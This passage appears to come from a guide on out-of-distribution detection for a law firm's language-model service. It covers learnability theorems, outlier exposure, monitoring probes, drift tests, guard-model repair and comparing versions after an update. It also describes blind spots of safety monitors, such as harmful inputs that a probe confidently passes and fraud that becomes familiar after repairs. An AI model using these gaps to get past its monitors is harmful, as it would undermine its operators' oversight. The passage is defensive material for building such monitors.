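*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, studies when an algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone to detect outliers, whatever they turn out to be. The analysis starts from a set of possible pairs of familiar and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for that set if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

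Detection is not learnable if the in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap without restriction. For example, medical questions make up 10% of the law firm's approved traffic. Whether flagging them reduces total errors depends on how often outsiders send them, and the firm can't learn that from approved messages, however many it collects.

Ruling out overlap between the two distributions doesn't make detection possible in general. Nearly every message a client sends is new, so the detector has to accept some texts that were not in its sample. For any such text, the sample is consistent both with a client sending it and with only a stranger sending it. Fang and colleagues prove impossibility results for this case too, under some further conditions, and conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally.

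One positive result is that, with fully connected networks and no overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of twenty tokens meet this condition, since there are about 10⁹⁴ of them. But the simplest algorithm with such a guarantee accepts the texts in its training sample and flags everything else. A guarantee that covers every distribution over these texts would need a sample of roughly 10⁹⁴ texts.

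Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for milder assumptions. They show that a lack of overlap between the familiar and OOD distributions is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the required sample size may differ from one distribution to another. Detection is learnable if every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a familiar example, which excludes every OOD input and causes fewer false alarms as examples fill the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the distributions don't overlap and their densities are sufficiently smooth.

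Filling the region is the hard part, because the number of examples needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Five examples can cover familiar inputs that occupy a line ten gaps long, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length takes almost four billion. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though real texts occupy only a small part of that space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

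Outlier examples change what theory can promise, but not completely. Yao and colleagues bound the error on future inputs by a sum:

training error + reducible error + shift error + terms for model complexity and sample size

The shift error is the largest possible disagreement between an ideal detector for the future inputs and any detector that is ideal on the training outliers. Adding new kinds of outliers can reduce it, but more training on the same ones doesn't. Suppose the firm's outliers are recipes and health questions. A detector that rejects only those two topics is ideal on them. If the firm adds questions about computers, that detector is no longer ideal, but one that rejects only the three topics is, and it accepts questions about football.

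The theorem guarantees only that a more diverse set doesn't raise the bound. It gives no estimate of how far the bound falls. It also assumes that no input belongs to both groups, an assumption that the firm's medical questions violate.

Yao and colleagues also blend pairs of outlier images to increase diversity. Compared with earlier methods, this cut the share of accepted OOD images by 24.4% with CIFAR-10 as the reference and by 43.8% with CIFAR-100. An operator can't blend two sentences directly in this way, but could blend their embeddings.

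### What partial coverage is worth

The impossibility results apply to algorithms that must work for every distribution in a large set. An operator handles one stream of traffic, and most of the OOD inputs in it may be of a few common kinds.

Suppose the noise covers the kinds of messages that make up 70% of the firm's OOD inputs. If the detector catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest, it catches 69% overall. If strangers start sending different kinds of messages and the covered share drops to 40%, the same detector catches only 48%, even though its threshold and false positive rate haven't changed. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular mix of inputs.

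None of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested was best on every kind of shift, but their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses to monitor Gemini for misuse. They also reduced errors with little extra computation by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination had a lower error than either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. It can't catch a harmful, unfamiliar input that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because the language model never sees it.

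### Checks before and after release

The firm can estimate how well its detector will catch unfamiliar inputs by training it on all but one kind of outlier, measuring how often it catches the missing kind, and repeating this for each kind. With six kinds, this takes six extra training runs. The lowest of the six detection rates is a better forecast than the average, because the next unexpected input may be further from the training data than any of the six kinds. The estimate will be too high if some kinds resemble each other, and the test covers only the kinds of outlier the firm has thought of.

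**Measure how well training texts cover current traffic.** The firm trains a small classifier to separate last week's messages from the detector's training texts, with clients' messages and noise together. The classifier's output gives each training text a weight w, which estimates how much more common texts like it are in current traffic. The effective sample size is then

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 999 training texts each have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500, the effective sample size is about 4, so the detector's behaviour on most of the current traffic depends on a few texts.

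This check needs no labels and little computing time, but it can miss messages unlike any training text, because they don't raise any text's weight. The firm should also measure how well the classifier separates the two sets. An AUROC close to 1 means most current messages lie outside the region where the detector was trained.

**The firm can compare two detectors trained on different noise.** They should mostly agree where training samples determine the answer, but they may disagree where both extrapolate, as the ReLU and RBF networks did at x = 10. The detectors' raw logits aren't comparable, because each is a ratio to a different noise distribution, so the firm should give each detector its own 1% threshold and compare the decisions.

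Reviewing every disagreement between the two detectors could require staff to check up to an additional 2% of familiar traffic, and running both detectors takes extra compute. Agreement is weak evidence when both use the same encoder. For example, the five guard models that Feng and colleagues combined made nearly the same mistakes.

The firm can test for drift in the OOD scores by counting flagged messages each day. With 10,000 familiar messages a day and a 1% threshold, it expects about 100 flags, give or take 10. If a new kind of message makes up 1% of the traffic and the detector flags all of it, the count doubles within a day. A test that compares the whole distribution of scores is far less sensitive to a small group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would need about 37,000 messages in each sample to detect a 1% change.

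Neither test can detect new inputs whose scores look ordinary. Comparing embeddings as well, as Seegmiller and Preum did, catches some of these, and so does reading a random sample of unflagged messages. If a sample of 300 contains no OOD input, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged messages are OOD. Reading the sample takes one person about a day and doesn't depend on any detector.

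Drift tests also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried to estimate answer quality directly, using the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities. They tested this on real conversations sorted into 11 categories. For some models, their estimates correlated with a judge model's ratings at up to 0.91 on categories left out of training. But the method worked for only four of the nine models, so an operator has to validate it on the deployed model before relying on it.

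### Repairs

Adding reviewed harmless messages to the reference is the least expensive repair, and twenty examples were enough for Swahili. The costs are reviewers' time and a new threshold, which requires fresh held-out messages. Gao gives the smallest number that can certify a false positive rate of α with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and certifying a rate of 1% requires 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the monitor's rule was to set no threshold.

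Making Swahili familiar to the detector also makes fraudulent Swahili messages look more familiar, so the firm has to rely on its guard model to catch them. Reviewers usually read only flagged messages, so this process corrects false alarms but not missed OOD inputs.

A guard model also needs repairs as traffic changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small wrapper that reads a safety classifier's internal representations, estimates the probability that its decision conflicts with the operator's policy, and reverses decisions that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the wrapper caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. In a deployment study with ten attack campaigns, each from a category of harm that the wrapper had not trained on, most episodes of drift needed no change to the classifier itself.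 Because the wrapper depends on the classifier's representations, it probably can't recover a distinction that they have lost.

After a model is updated, it is safest to refit any detector that reads its activations. Sahoo and colleagues want to require this, along with a labelled test set that the operator keeps up to date. To refit the detector, the operator must store the original messages, because activations from the old model are useless for the new one. Storing them may conflict with the operator's duty to delete clients' data.

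*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes a simple way to compare the system before and after an update. The operator runs both versions on a fixed set of stored requests and on a fresh set of shifted ones, and counts how often their decisions differ:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

The action the system takes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person, is g, and D is the share of stored messages for which g changes between versions. Suppose the old and new detectors each flag 20 of 2,000 stored messages, with only 5 in common. The flag rate is 1% both times, but D is 1.5% because 30 decisions have changed. Someone can read those 30 messages in an hour. D doesn't show which version was right, and it doesn't count cases where both versions answer a question but the new answer is wrong.
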